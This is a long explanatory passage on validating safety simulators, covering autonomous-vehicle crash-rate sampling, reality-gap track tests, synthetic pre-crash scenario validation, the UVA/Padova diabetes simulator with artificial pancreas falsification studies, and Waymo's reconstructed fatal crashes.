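The unlit lorry shows how a sampler can overlook one kind of failure and still produce a confident estimate. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) describes this danger for black-box systems in general. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) analyses a case with two failure regions and a sampler aimed at only one of them. The estimate is too low, but its measured error is small with high probability, so the tester has no warning.

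Measured precision is therefore a poor guide to when to stop testing, because a tester who stops as soon as the error looks small enough is likely to stop before a crash with a large weight appears.

Both papers recommend dividing the failures into regions, finding the most probable failure in each, and sampling around each of those failures. Finding every region is the hard part. The 2020 paper proposes learning the shape of the failure set from simulations and offers a guarantee for the result. As with the gearbox, such a guarantee must depend on an assumption about the system that black-box tests alone cannot confirm.

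The Michigan method is weak at finding failures that a human driver would easily avoid. To decide which surrounding car is the most dangerous, the program must predict how the car under test will react. Liu and colleagues treat that car's software as a black box, so they base the prediction on a model of human driving. The program therefore rates situations that are easy for a human as harmless and leaves the traffic as it is. If the software fails in one of them, as it did in the small roundabout, the failure appears no more often than it would in ordinary traffic.

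If the car on the 400-metre highway had a fault of this kind, and the fault caused as many crashes as all other causes combined, a tester would have a 1.4% chance of seeing even one crash from it in 91,000 runs. The other 98.6% of the time, the tester would report half the true crash rate and believe that figure was accurate to within 30%.

Feng and colleagues knew that a sampler can hide crashes, so they fixed the rule for collecting training data. Their network also never reduces the probability of ordinary manoeuvres to zero, so the estimate remains unbiased relative to the driving model. Their strongest evidence is the comparison with 234 million ordinary runs, where a large group of missed crashes would probably have shown up. But repeating that check for every new car would require the runs that the method is supposed to avoid.

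### Simulated drivers and real crash records

Even a sampler that missed nothing would only give the crash rate in simulated traffic. Feng and colleagues define "unbiased" in this narrow sense, as having the same expected value as a test in their model of ordinary driving. They argue that the model's results can represent real-world safety because the model is built entirely from recorded driving.

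But the curse of rarity applies to those recordings too. For the cut-in task, Liu and colleagues used 11,701 recorded cut-ins. A set that size has an 89% chance of missing a kind of cut-in that happens once in 100,000, and the crashes that matter most may begin with behaviour at least as rare. CCAT, a research centre that helped to fund the work, reports in *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023) that roadside sensors in Ann Arbor and Detroit now collect driving data for the Mcity simulations and that more are planned, which will help with moderately rare behaviour first.

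Standard traffic models are also unrealistic because their drivers never crash. Liu and colleagues therefore gave each simulated driver a small probability of overlooking a nearby vehicle, traffic light or sign for a while. They then adjusted the probabilities of different errors, by a factor of between a half and two in each round, until the simulated crashes resembled those in Michigan's records from 2016 to 2021. The simulator produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records.

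Liu and colleagues say this agreement confirms that the simulated traffic is realistic, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because they had tuned the model to the same records. Different mistakes can also produce the same number of crashes. Drivers might run red lights at 20 miles per hour in one model and at 50 in another, with the frequency adjusted so that the crash totals match. An automated car that brakes quickly could avoid most of the slow drivers but few of the fast ones, so its estimated crash rate would depend heavily on which model the tester chose. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies biases in how existing simulators represent drivers' behaviour, vehicles' movements and the mix of situations. It proposes retrieving real crashes that resemble the current scene and using them to guide the simulated drivers.

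Neither the 2023 study nor its successors compare a car's estimated crash rate with the same car's record on public roads, which would be a more demanding check. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that closing the gap between simulation and reality is one of the greatest challenges, because simulated drivers may not behave like people and the team's tests of Autoware.Universe gave the software the true positions of all other road users. They suggest adding simulated sensors. The tests also assumed daylight and sunny or cloudy weather.

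These uncertainties matter little for Autoware.Universe. Even if its estimated crash rate were ten times too high, it would still be a hundred times worse than human drivers. But a car ready for public roads should crash at most about as often as people do. For such a car, a twofold error in the driving model could determine whether it appears safer or more dangerous than a human driver.

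## Repeating simulated failures on a test track

A failure in a simulator matters only if the real car would fail in the same situation. Testers can check this directly by staging the situation on a closed track, with a dummy in place of the person. They call any difference between the two outcomes a reality gap. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attempt with a self-driving car and a hesitant pedestrian. Five of the eight track runs that repeated simulated failures were also unsafe, and 14 of the 15 that repeated simulated passes were safe.

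### From 1,294 simulated crossings to 23 real ones

In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops in the road and then walks on. Fremont and colleagues wrote it in Scenic, a programming language that lets a scenario use ranges of values instead of fixed numbers. The pedestrian set off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walked 4 to 7 metres before stopping, and stood still for 1 to 3 seconds. A program called VerifAI drew values from these ranges and ran each combination in a simulated copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. A run failed if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres.

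Roughly 26 of the 1,294 simulated cases (about 2%) failed. The team chose seven cases to repeat on the track: two failures, three passes that lay close to failures, and two passes surrounded by other passes. They left out a second group of failures, in which the pedestrian set off late, because those were harder to reproduce with their equipment.

The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. A motor pulled the dummy across the road on a platform, and someone started the motor by hand when a countdown ended. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs.

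Only one of the five repeated failures was a collision, in which the car braked, crept forward several times while the dummy stood still, and then hit it. Across the 23 runs, 62.5% of simulated failures and 93.3% of simulated passes repeated on the track. With so few runs, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 91% for failures and from 68% to almost 100% for passes. Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because the runs covered only seven cases.

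The same case could also end very differently from one run to the next. In five runs of one case, the closest approach varied from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. A case therefore has a probability of failure, which a single simulated run cannot measure. If a case fails half the time on the track, one track run and one run in a perfect simulator will disagree half the time.

Fremont and colleagues fed the timings measured in four track runs into the simulator and simulated each run five times to separate this kind of chance from real error. The simulated drives differed from each other even though the simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or the connection between the two programs. But on average they were about four times as far from the real drive as from one another. For instance, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not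 fully model a slight uphill slope.

The track recordings also suggested why the car had failed. In four of the six unsafe runs, Apollo switched back and forth between letting the pedestrian pass and going first. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The collision happened after Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Fremont and colleagues diagnosed only the track runs, so some of these failures may have had different causes from the simulated failures they were meant to repeat.

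### False failures and missed failures

A simulator can be wrong in two ways, and the track runs include examples of both. A false failure occurs only in simulation, and engineers waste time trying to fix it. A missed failure occurs only in reality, so the car may reach the public with a fault that nobody is looking for.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe in simulation** | 5 repeated failures | 3 false failures |
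| **Safe in simulation** | 1 missed failure | 14 repeated passes |

A tester who takes only simulated failures to the track can fill in only the top row of the table. The tester would learn that five of the eight simulated failures were real, but not how many real failures the simulation missed.

The bottom row also represents far more cases, since about 1,268 of the simulated cases passed. If one in 15 of them would fail on the track, the simulator missed about 85 failures, compared with about 16 real failures among the 26 it found. The estimate of 85 is probably too high, because the team deliberately chose some passes close to failures. None of the five runs of the two clearly safe cases failed, but that only shows, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate for such cases is below 45%.

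Testing near known failures uncovered the one failure that simulation had missed, but the simulator's score did not indicate it. The car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian on the track, but had stayed 5.85 metres away in simulation, farther than in one of the two cases chosen as clearly safe.

By the 3/n rule, showing that fewer than 1% of simulated passes fail in reality would take about 300 track runs without a failure, or six days of driving at this team's pace. Showing that fewer than one in 10,000 fail would take 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 600 days. These figures cover only one intersection with one pedestrian.

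Few researchers compare verdicts. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measured the gap or tried to reduce it. The most common measurements, used in 107 studies, compared sensor data or what the software recognised in it, but a simulated street can look very much like the real one and still produce the wrong verdict. Only 34 studies reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported how often the system passed its tests or had to hand over control.

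### Tracing the errors with a model car

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) looked for the source of such errors with a small model car on indoor tracks. They split the reality gap into three parts. The perception gap is the difference between simulated and real sensor data, the actuation gap is the difference in how the vehicle moves in response to the same command, and the behaviour gap is the difference in driving that these two cause.

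They tested the car in four set-ups. In the first, pure simulation, everything was virtual. In the second, a real car moved around the room while its software received simulated sensor data. In the third, mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual objects blended in. In the fourth, the car, sensors and obstacles were all real.

The team also used two kinds of driving software. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The other used a depth sensor to locate obstacles and a separate planner to choose a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. On an easy course, neither program failed in any set-up. The table gives the failures on a harder course and in an unfamiliar room.

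| Software and course | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the hard course, the simulator produced only false failures for the camera software and missed every failure of the depth-sensor software. In the unfamiliar room, it also missed every failure of the camera software. A developer therefore could not have corrected for the errors by assuming the simulator was always too harsh or always too lenient.

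With the same throttle setting, the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one, and it turned left in a circle with a radius 45% too small. Using a real car removed nearly all of this actuation gap, but the camera software still failed all five runs on the hard course. The failures disappeared only when the software received real images, which suggests that the perception gap caused them.

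Lambertenghi and colleagues tested the cause more directly for the depth-sensor software by bypassing the sensor and giving the planner the true position of every obstacle. The real car then completed all eight runs. Its earlier failures had come from perception, and they did not appear in simulation because the simulated sensor data were too clean.

Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every row, but each row had only three to eight runs, so some of the agreement could be luck. The car was a toy on a track a few metres across, and the simulator's images were not fully photorealistic. The team expects similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, but to a different degree.

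### When two simulators disagree

Because track tests are slow, testers often check a fast, simple simulator against a slow, detailed one. Sorokin and colleagues did this with two driving systems and four simulators, in more than 27,000 runs. They tested Autoware Mini in CARLA and in the simpler simulator described at the start. They tested FrenetiX, which plans a car's path, in the detailed simulator BeamNG.tech and in the two-dimensional simulator CommonRoad.

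The team first ran 592 scenarios in a simple simulator and a detailed one. The two simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX.

These rates overstate how well the simulators agreed about failures, because most scenarios were safe in both. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. By the paper's precision figures, the detailed simulator confirmed less than 10% of the failures that a simple one reported. If each simulator had reported failures just as often but independently of the other, they would have agreed about 78% of the time for one driving system and 67% for the other, so the actual agreement was hardly better than chance.

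The precision and recall figures reported by Sorokin and colleagues imply that the simple simulators produced about two or three false failures for every real one they missed, although the paper says that missed failures were more common.

Their program, SimFusion, learns from the paired runs to predict whether two simulators will agree on a new scenario, using only the scenario's settings, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian. If the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, the scenario runs in the simple simulator. Otherwise, it runs in the detailed one. In the same search time, SimFusion found an average of 156 confirmed failures per search, compared with 74 when every scenario ran in the detailed simulator, and it used 31% fewer detailed runs.

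SimFusion found only 17% more failures for Autoware Mini, and 22% more for FrenetiX, than choosing the simulator for each scenario at random did. Most of its gain therefore seems to have come from mixing fast runs with slow ones, and the rest from the prediction.

Sorokin and colleagues also checked scenarios that had passed in simulation, which track testers tend not to do. They sampled scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and had never been run in the detailed one. When run in the detailed simulator, 20% of the sample for emergency braking and 16% of the sample for FrenetiX proved to be failures that the simple simulator had missed. Such checks are easier between simulators than on a track because they need no physical setup.

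But a confirmed failure here is one that also happened in CARLA or BeamNG.tech, which are both simulators, and two simulators can agree because they share a mistake. For example, on the hard course, the model car's camera software failed every run both in pure simulation and in the real car with simulated sensor data, but the fully real car passed every run. The first two set-ups agreed because they used the same artificial images. Disagreement between simulators is more informative because it shows that at least one of them is wrong.

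### Why fatal crashes resist this check

A simulator's validity is how closely its results match reality for a stated use. When that use is to predict deaths, testers cannot repeat the predicted event with a person in the road, so every check relies on a substitute.

The dummy is the most obvious limitation. Its makers designed it to look like a pedestrian to cameras and other sensors, but in these tests it moved in a straight line at 1 metre per second and could not jump back or hurry when the car came close. It therefore cannot reproduce cases where a pedestrian's reaction would decide whether the crash happens.

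Track tests are also limited in speed. In the part of GoMentum Station that Fremont and colleagues used, cars must stay below 30 miles per hour. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which engineers ran the real car only at low speed and only where the simulation predicted that the manoeuvre would succeed. The real car reached at most 5.6 metres per second, compared with 12.8 in simulation. Sideways acceleration on the same curve grows with the square of speed, so it would be about five times as great at the higher speed. A simulator that is accurate at 5.6 metres per second can still be wrong at 12.8, because the tyres are closer to losing their grip.

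The comparison was still useful because it exposed a defect in how the simulator related sideways acceleration to body roll. But the engineers tested only where they expected success, so the top row of the table is blank and the bottom row covers only the safest cases.

Testers often count near misses instead of crashes, and how well this works depends on what distance they treat as unsafe. Fremont and colleagues measured distance from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 metres from its front bumper but only 0.95 metres from its side. At 2.4 metres, which counts as unsafe, the centre of the pedestrian could be 30 centimetres from the bumper or almost a metre and a half from the door. This is one reason only one of the six unsafe runs included a collision. Counting near misses gives the tester more data, but near misses predict crashes only if the two rise and fall together. A software change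 might prevent many harmless close passes without fixing the rare case in which the car never detects the pedestrian.

Mixed reality avoids some of these problems, because a real car can drive at full speed towards a virtual pedestrian without hurting anyone. But the pedestrian is the one part of the scene that the sensors do not really detect, and artificial images were the source of the problem for the model car's camera software.

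### Crash records are few and uneven

Records of real crashes could replace some of these substitutes. Waymo has used them to reconstruct individual fatal crashes, as a later section describes. But such records are scarcer than the number of crashes suggests, as Wu (2026) shows in *Generation and Validation of Representative Pre-Crash Scenarios*, a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden.

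A large American crash database contains 1,125 rear-end crashes, but only 113 have recorder data from both cars. Most recorders also store speed too rarely to capture a sudden reaction. A car braking hard at 7 m/s² loses 25 km/h between readings taken one second apart.

Each source also has its own limits. The American database covers only crashes in which at least one vehicle had to be towed. A German one covers only crashes with injuries, and investigators reconstructed the last five seconds of each from physical evidence. Wu warns that such reconstructions may depend more on the software and the investigators' assumptions than on what happened. A third project recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,300 American vehicles, but nearly all the crashes it captured were minor.

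Simulated traffic has the same gaps when its drivers are based on recordings of everyday driving, as in the Michigan tests. Researchers therefore combine the sources to generate artificial versions of the last seconds before a crash, called synthetic pre-crash scenarios. They then have to show that these scenarios are close enough to real ones.

### How close is close enough?

Wu points out that failing to find a difference between two sets of crashes, which is what the usual statistical tests look for, does not show that the sets are equivalent. Suppose that the driver braked hard in 10 out of 20 real crashes and in 14 out of 20 synthetic ones. Although 50% and 70% are far apart, a standard test would find no significant difference, because 20 crashes of each kind are too few to rule out chance. With a million of each, the test would find a significant difference between 50.0% and 50.2%,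 even though a gap that small hardly matters.

Wu, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Practical validation of synthetic pre-crash scenarios*, instead set a tolerance in advance and ask whether the difference falls inside it. They divide a reference set of crashes into five groups of equal size, for example by risk of injury, and count how many synthetic crashes fall into each group. They then multiply each group's difference by a weight, w, which is larger for crashes that would still injure people if the car had the safety system under study. The two sets count as equivalent only if

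largest value of w × |synthetic share − reference share| / reference share ≤ 0.10

and

sum of w × |synthetic share − reference share| ≤ 0.05.

Both conditions must hold with 95% probability, given the uncertainty in the data. Groups of crashes in which people get hurt have larger weights, so an error of the same size counts for more there. In an illustration from the paper, each group contains 20% of the reference crashes. One group has a weight of 0.2 and contains 16% of the synthetic crashes, so its shortfall of a fifth counts as 0.04. Another has a weight of 2 and contains 22%, so its excess of a tenth counts as 0.20, which is enough to fail the test.

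The team applied the test to rear-end crashes and an automatic emergency braking system. They compared four measures: injury risk, how hard each of the two cars braked, and the last moment at which full braking could have prevented the crash. The raw German records failed on three of the four because they contain too many severe crashes. After the team gave the severe crashes less weight, the records passed on all four. A set of 7,888 crashes from simulated traffic failed on all four.

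The German records' success is less impressive because the team had chosen the weights to match the injury risk in the reference set. That nearly guaranteed a pass on injury risk, and the other measures tend to change along with it. No complete record of real American rear-end crashes exists, so the reference set is itself a sample of 200 crashes from a model of them. The test therefore shows only that one approximation resembles another. The simulated traffic's failure is weak evidence against the traffic model, because Wu and colleagues built that set as a demonstration and had to assume that its drivers crash as often as people do in the same situations.

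The test's main strength is that it requires researchers to state beforehand how much error they will accept and where error would do most harm. Someone still has to choose the limits of 0.10 and 0.05, and the official criteria for simulators, covered in a later section, require similar judgements. Wu and colleagues have so far applied the method only to rear-end crashes, in which both cars move along the same line, because existing records are not reliable enough to model sideways movement. The method does not yet cover cases such as a pedestrian hesitating in front of a turning car.

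## The artificial pancreas: a simulator accepted in place of animal trials

Researchers have been able to check the best-known simulator for automatic insulin pumps against tests on patients, because doctors can step in before anyone's blood sugar falls too far. Engineers cannot drive a test car at a real pedestrian to make the same kind of check. In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials. Its early version simulated low blood sugar poorly, and a pump's mistakes at those levels can kill.

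### An overdose that the pump cannot take back

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin, a hormone that lowers blood glucose. Patients need insulin from injections or a pump for life. An artificial pancreas automates part of this treatment. A sensor under the skin estimates blood glucose every few minutes, a control algorithm calculates how much insulin to give, and a pump delivers it under the skin. In many designs, the patient still has to order an extra dose, called a bolus, for each meal.

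The usual target is 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dl). Too little insulin leaves the level too high, which damages the kidneys, eyes and nerves over the years and can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of waste products from fat. Too much insulin is the more urgent danger. The brain runs mainly on glucose and can store only a few minutes' supply, so severe hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar) can cause seizures, coma and death. A pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so even after it stops, the insulin under the skin keeps entering the blood.

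Doctors cannot give patients overdoses to see what happens, so developers try such cases on a computer. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the simulator that the universities of Virginia and Padova built for this. In one test, a faulty pump began emptying its 300-unit reservoir at full speed into a virtual patient whose glucose had been steady at 110 mg/dl. If the patient was extremely sensitive to insulin, glucose fell to 70 mg/dl in 37.5 minutes. By then the pump had delivered about as much insulin as the average virtual adult uses in two days. In a patient with very low sensitivity, the same fall took more than two hours.

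### How the researchers made 300 virtual patients

The simulator is a set of equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body. Glucose enters the blood from meals and from the liver. The brain and red blood cells use it at a constant rate, and the kidneys remove some when the level is very high. Muscle and fat use it at the rate

(a + bX) × G/(K + G),

where G is the glucose in those tissues and X is the effect of insulin, which lags behind the amount in the blood. The constants a, b and K differ from person to person, and a larger b means greater sensitivity to insulin. Because G/(K + G) shrinks as G falls, the equation implies that the same insulin removes less glucose when glucose is low. The full model has 26 such constants. Kovatchev and colleagues added the errors of three commercial sensors and the delivery patterns of two pumps.

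The measurements behind the virtual patients came from people without diabetes. In a doctoral thesis on the simulator, Visentin explains that 204 volunteers ate a meal containing a tracer, a labelled form of glucose, while researchers infused two more tracers into their veins. The tracers let the researchers measure separately how fast glucose arrived from the meal, how fast the liver produced it and how fast the body used it. Measuring blood glucose alone would not have been enough, because a person whose liver makes little glucose and whose muscles use little can have the same level as someone in whom both rates are high.

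The team fitted the model to each volunteer, which showed how the constants vary from person to person and which vary together. To simulate patients with diabetes, they replaced the body's own insulin with a pump and adjusted some averages, for example by raising the liver's glucose output. They assumed that people with diabetes differ from one another in the same way as people without it. They then randomly drew 100 simulated adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, with higher insulin sensitivity for the children and lower for the adolescents.

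### What the FDA accepted

The FDA accepted the simulator in place of animals for preclinical tests of control algorithms. In April 2008, based on simulations alone, the agency allowed a human trial of one such algorithm. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that hundreds of varied virtual patients represent the differences between people better than a few animals do. They also note that the FDA had accepted the simulator for certain experiments, not approved it, and that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in patients.

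According to *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014), the FDA had accepted both the 2008 version and its 2013 successor only for simulating a single meal. A person's response to insulin changes over the day, but these versions kept it constant. The same meal therefore produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner, as *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (2026) explains.

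### Checks against patients

Kovatchev and colleagues compared the simulated sensor errors with readings from 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients. Errors above 30 mg/dl made up 2.3% of the real readings and 2.8% of the simulated ones. A statistical test found no significant difference. That does not prove that the two sets are equivalent, as Wu pointed out for crash data, but the percentages are close. The team also reproduced glucose curves from children in a clinical trial and from adults in whom doctors had induced moderate hypoglycaemia.

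Visentin nevertheless considered the simulator unvalidated for people with type 1 diabetes, and set out to compare it with a trial in Charlottesville, Padova and Montpellier. Doctors there had admitted 24 adults twice for 22 hours each time, once with their usual pump settings and once with a control algorithm. Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli later reported that the simulator was representative of a trial population. But a simulator can match a group without predicting what will happen to one patient on one night. The trial was also too small to check rare events. By the 3/n rule, something that never happened in 48 admissions could still happen in up to about 6% of admissions.

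Dalla Man and colleagues say that the 2013 version of the simulator reproduces the real range of the carbohydrate ratio, the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. Its virtual adults average 15.9 grams, compared with 10.5 in the 2008 version. But 20 real patients in a study at the Mayo research centre in Minnesota, whose data Visentin used, averaged 8.6. These patients were slightly heavier than the virtual adults, and their doctors would not have set the ratio by the simulator's exact rule, but the gap is still large. If the 20 are typical, a mealtime dose that suits a real patient could push a virtual patient's blood sugar too low, and the test would record a false failure.

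### The error at low glucose

The 2008 version had the opposite fault during hypoglycaemia. Experiments had shown that insulin's effect paradoxically grows once glucose falls below a certain level, but the original equation had glucose use tailing off. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (2019) states that this version underestimated hypoglycaemia. The simulator could therefore miss failures by passing a controller that would give a patient a dangerous amount of insulin.

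For the 2013 version, Dalla Man and colleagues replaced bX in the equation with

bX × (1 + r × risk).

The risk term is zero when glucose is at or above the patient's normal level, grows as glucose falls, and stays constant below 60 mg/dl. The revised simulator also includes glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose when the level drops. Without it, the simulated body had too little defence against low glucose, so the two corrections have opposite effects.

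The team tested the new term on data from 32 patients with type 1 diabetes. Doctors had kept the patients' insulin high and controlled their glucose with an infusion, then let the glucose fall by 1 mg/dl a minute to 50 mg/dl. The team fitted a simpler model containing the new term to the readings taken before glucose reached 60 mg/dl, then used it to predict the later readings. The predictions were too low. The team had expected this and attributed the gap to the body's defences against low glucose, which the simpler model left out.

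That explanation is plausible, but the predictions would also have been too low if the new term had exaggerated insulin's effect. The doctors had not used tracers, so nobody could separate the two causes, and the test could hardly have shown that the term was wrong. The readings also stopped at 50 mg/dl, so they provide no check on deeper hypoglycaemia. For the glucagon response, Visentin reports that the team again relied on people without diabetes, who had been given insulin to lower their glucose. The response fades over the years in people with diabetes, so the team assigned each virtual patient a duration of diabetes and weakened the response accordingly.

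*The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version that extended the simulator from a single meal to a full day. This version includes daily changes in insulin sensitivity and the rise in glucose that many patients have at night.

### Searching for a dangerous night

Developers usually test a controller on a fixed set of meals for each virtual patient and report averages. In *Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas*, Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues (2015) instead used a search to set the conditions of each simulated night. They wrote six safety properties in temporal logic, as in the gearbox competition, and tested an overnight controller they had modelled on a published design. The search could vary the size and time of dinner and a later snack, the size of the patient's bolus, and the timing of the bolus by up to 15 minutes either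 way. It could also add an error of up to 20 mg/dl to each sensor reading, taken every five minutes. In total, the search had about 130 values to set.

| Safety property | Result | Worst case found |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose never falls below 70 mg/dl | No failure found | About 75 |
| Glucose never exceeds 350 | Failure in under 5 seconds | 472 |
| The controller gives no insulin when glucose is 90 or lower | Failure in about 90 seconds | Insulin given below the limit |
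| Glucose stays at or below 200 around waking | No failure found | 180 |
| Glucose never stays at 240 or above for 3 hours | Failure within 3 seconds | Prolonged high glucose |
| Glucose never stays at 70 or below for 2.5 hours | No failure found | At or below 85 for 2.5 hours |

The limits of the search may explain why the two results for low glucose look reassuring. The published maximum for the bolus is 0.01 units of insulin per gram of carbohydrate, or 1.5 units for a dinner of 150 grams. The average virtual adult of 2008 would need about 14 units. Unless the published maximum is a misprint, the search could test far too little insulin at dinner but never too much, so it left out the most obvious way to cause hypoglycaemia. Cameron and colleagues themselves say that such searches offer very weak mathematical guarantees.

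*Formal verification of Artificial Pancreas* (Kumar, 2016), a master's thesis from the same research group, allowed doses of up to 0.2 units per gram, about twice what that average adult needs. Kumar also tested the actual software of a different controller, which predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, stops the pump if the prediction is below 80 mg/dl, and adds insulin if glucose is heading too high. The search found violations of eight of ten properties.

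In five runs, the controller resumed insulin while glucose was at or below 70 mg/dl, because sensor errors made it appear to be rising. In another run, the bolus was too small and sensor errors caused the controller to stop the pump while glucose was above 300 mg/dl. Kumar also simulated the same night with and without the controller, much as Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS. The search found a night on which the patient became hypoglycaemic with the controller but stayed above 80 mg/dl without it.

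### Were the failures realistic?

Neither study included clinicians' ratings of how realistic its failures were. David Maahs, a doctor at a children's diabetes centre in Denver, co-wrote the first and sat on the committee for the second, but his involvement does not replace having several clinicians judge each case.

Kumar names sensor error as probably the most important cause of the failures and calls for more realistic limits on it. The size of each error was realistic, since the search could use errors of at most 20 mg/dl and 8.7% of the errors in readings from 56 real sensors were larger. But the search could choose each of about 120 errors separately, while a real sensor's successive errors tend to be related. A run of errors that imitates rising glucose at the wrong moment might be common or almost impossible. A search that weighed the probability of each sequence, as adaptive stress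 testing does for aircraft, could rank these failures by likelihood. The simulator already contains a model of sensor error that could supply the probabilities.

Kumar notes that the patient model lacked the body's defences against low glucose, so it may have been inaccurate when glucose was low. Both searches simulated a dinner and a snack, although Dalla Man and colleagues warn that these versions of the simulator give unrealistic results for more than one meal.

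Kumar partly avoided the problem by replacing the patient with arbitrary smooth glucose curves. This shows how the controller reacts to a pattern of readings without relying on a model of the body, but it cannot show whether the reaction would harm anyone. Some reactions, such as adding insulin when glucose is low, are mistakes whether or not they would cause harm.

At least one failure appeared both in simulation and in people. Kovatchev and colleagues found in simulation that a common type of controller tended to give too much insulin after a meal and cause hypoglycaemia a few hours later. Doctors had reported the same effect in patients.

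*Model-based falsification of an artificial pancreas control system*, by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, applied the search method to the unmodified software of an overnight controller that was already in phase II trials, the middle stage of testing in patients.

### Controllers that learn, and the regulator's position

The FDA has become more open to simulated evidence. In April 2025 it announced a plan to phase out animal-testing requirements for antibody drugs, with computer models among the replacements. The accepted uses for diabetes had already grown by 2020, when *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* listed new types of insulin and glucose sensors alongside the artificial pancreas. But all of these uses come before human trials, and papers from 2026 still describe the simulator as a replacement for animal tests.

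The controllers have changed more. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with a separate safety limiter. The experiment used ten virtual adults and ten virtual children. The paper describes the simulator as "approved" by the FDA, the word Kovatchev and colleagues had warned against. Even if a controller succeeded with all 20 of a randomly chosen set of virtual patients, it could still fail for up to about 14% of all virtual patients, at 95% confidence. Errors in the simulator also matter more when a controller learns from it. If the simulator underestimates hypoglycaemia, the controller can learn to give doses that are too large, and a test in the same simulator will not reveal the mistake.

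*Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* (2026) presents a platform for testing the safety and security of such devices in real time. The platform's glucose values differed from those of the Virginia and Padova simulator by less than 1 mg/dl on average. It therefore reproduces the simulator closely, including any errors in how the simulator models patients.

### Why doctors could check more than car engineers can

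The driving simulators described earlier have no equivalent of the tracer experiments. The Michigan team's simulated drivers, for example, could match the crash records for the wrong reasons. The tracer experiments removed much of that uncertainty for glucose by measuring its separate flows in people, though most of them did not have diabetes.

Doctors can also approach the danger gradually. In the experiment with 32 patients, glucose fell slowly enough for a doctor to stop at 50 mg/dl and give more glucose. Even the simulated patient with the jammed pump and extreme insulin sensitivity took over half an hour to reach 70 mg/dl, whereas the car on the wet road had about two seconds before it reached the pedestrian. Developers can therefore begin trials with a day in hospital, where staff draw blood every 15 minutes if a patient's glucose is getting low, and then move on to several days outside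 it. Each stage can expose errors in the simulator before the next one puts patients at greater risk.

This protection is weakest at home at night, when the patient and family may be asleep. Later trials cover such use. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*, for example, followed children aged 7 to 13 who used a commercial system for three months, and counted cases of severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis. But the 3/n rule limits these trials too. Suppose 100 patients used a system for 90 days without a severe episode. If each day counts as a separate trial, this result would show, at 95% confidence, only that a patient has such an episode less often than about once every eight years. Among a million users, that could still mean about 120,000 episodes a year.

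## Waymo: simulated fatal crashes compared with the road record

Most companies that simulate driverless cars have driven too little on public roads to compare the results with real driving. Waymo has now driven more than 270 million driverless miles. In 2021 its software avoided a collision in 84 of 91 simulations based on real fatal crashes. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes on the road than human drivers would have had. But its recalls in 2025 and 2026 were for cars that passed stopped school buses or entered closed freeway lanes, and neither figure includes such failures unless someone gets hurt.

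### Rebuilding ten years of fatal crashes

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) began with all 107 fatal crashes recorded in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Waymo was already carrying passengers there without a driver. The researchers, all from Waymo, asked the authorities for police reports, photographs, witness statements and data from the cars' recorders, and received usable material on 92 crashes. Engineers at an outside firm, who did not know which company would use their work or for what, then worked out how each vehicle had moved before the impact. The researchers excluded roads that had changed, roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, and drivers of motorcycles, lorries and vehicles with trailers, which left 72 crashes to simulate.

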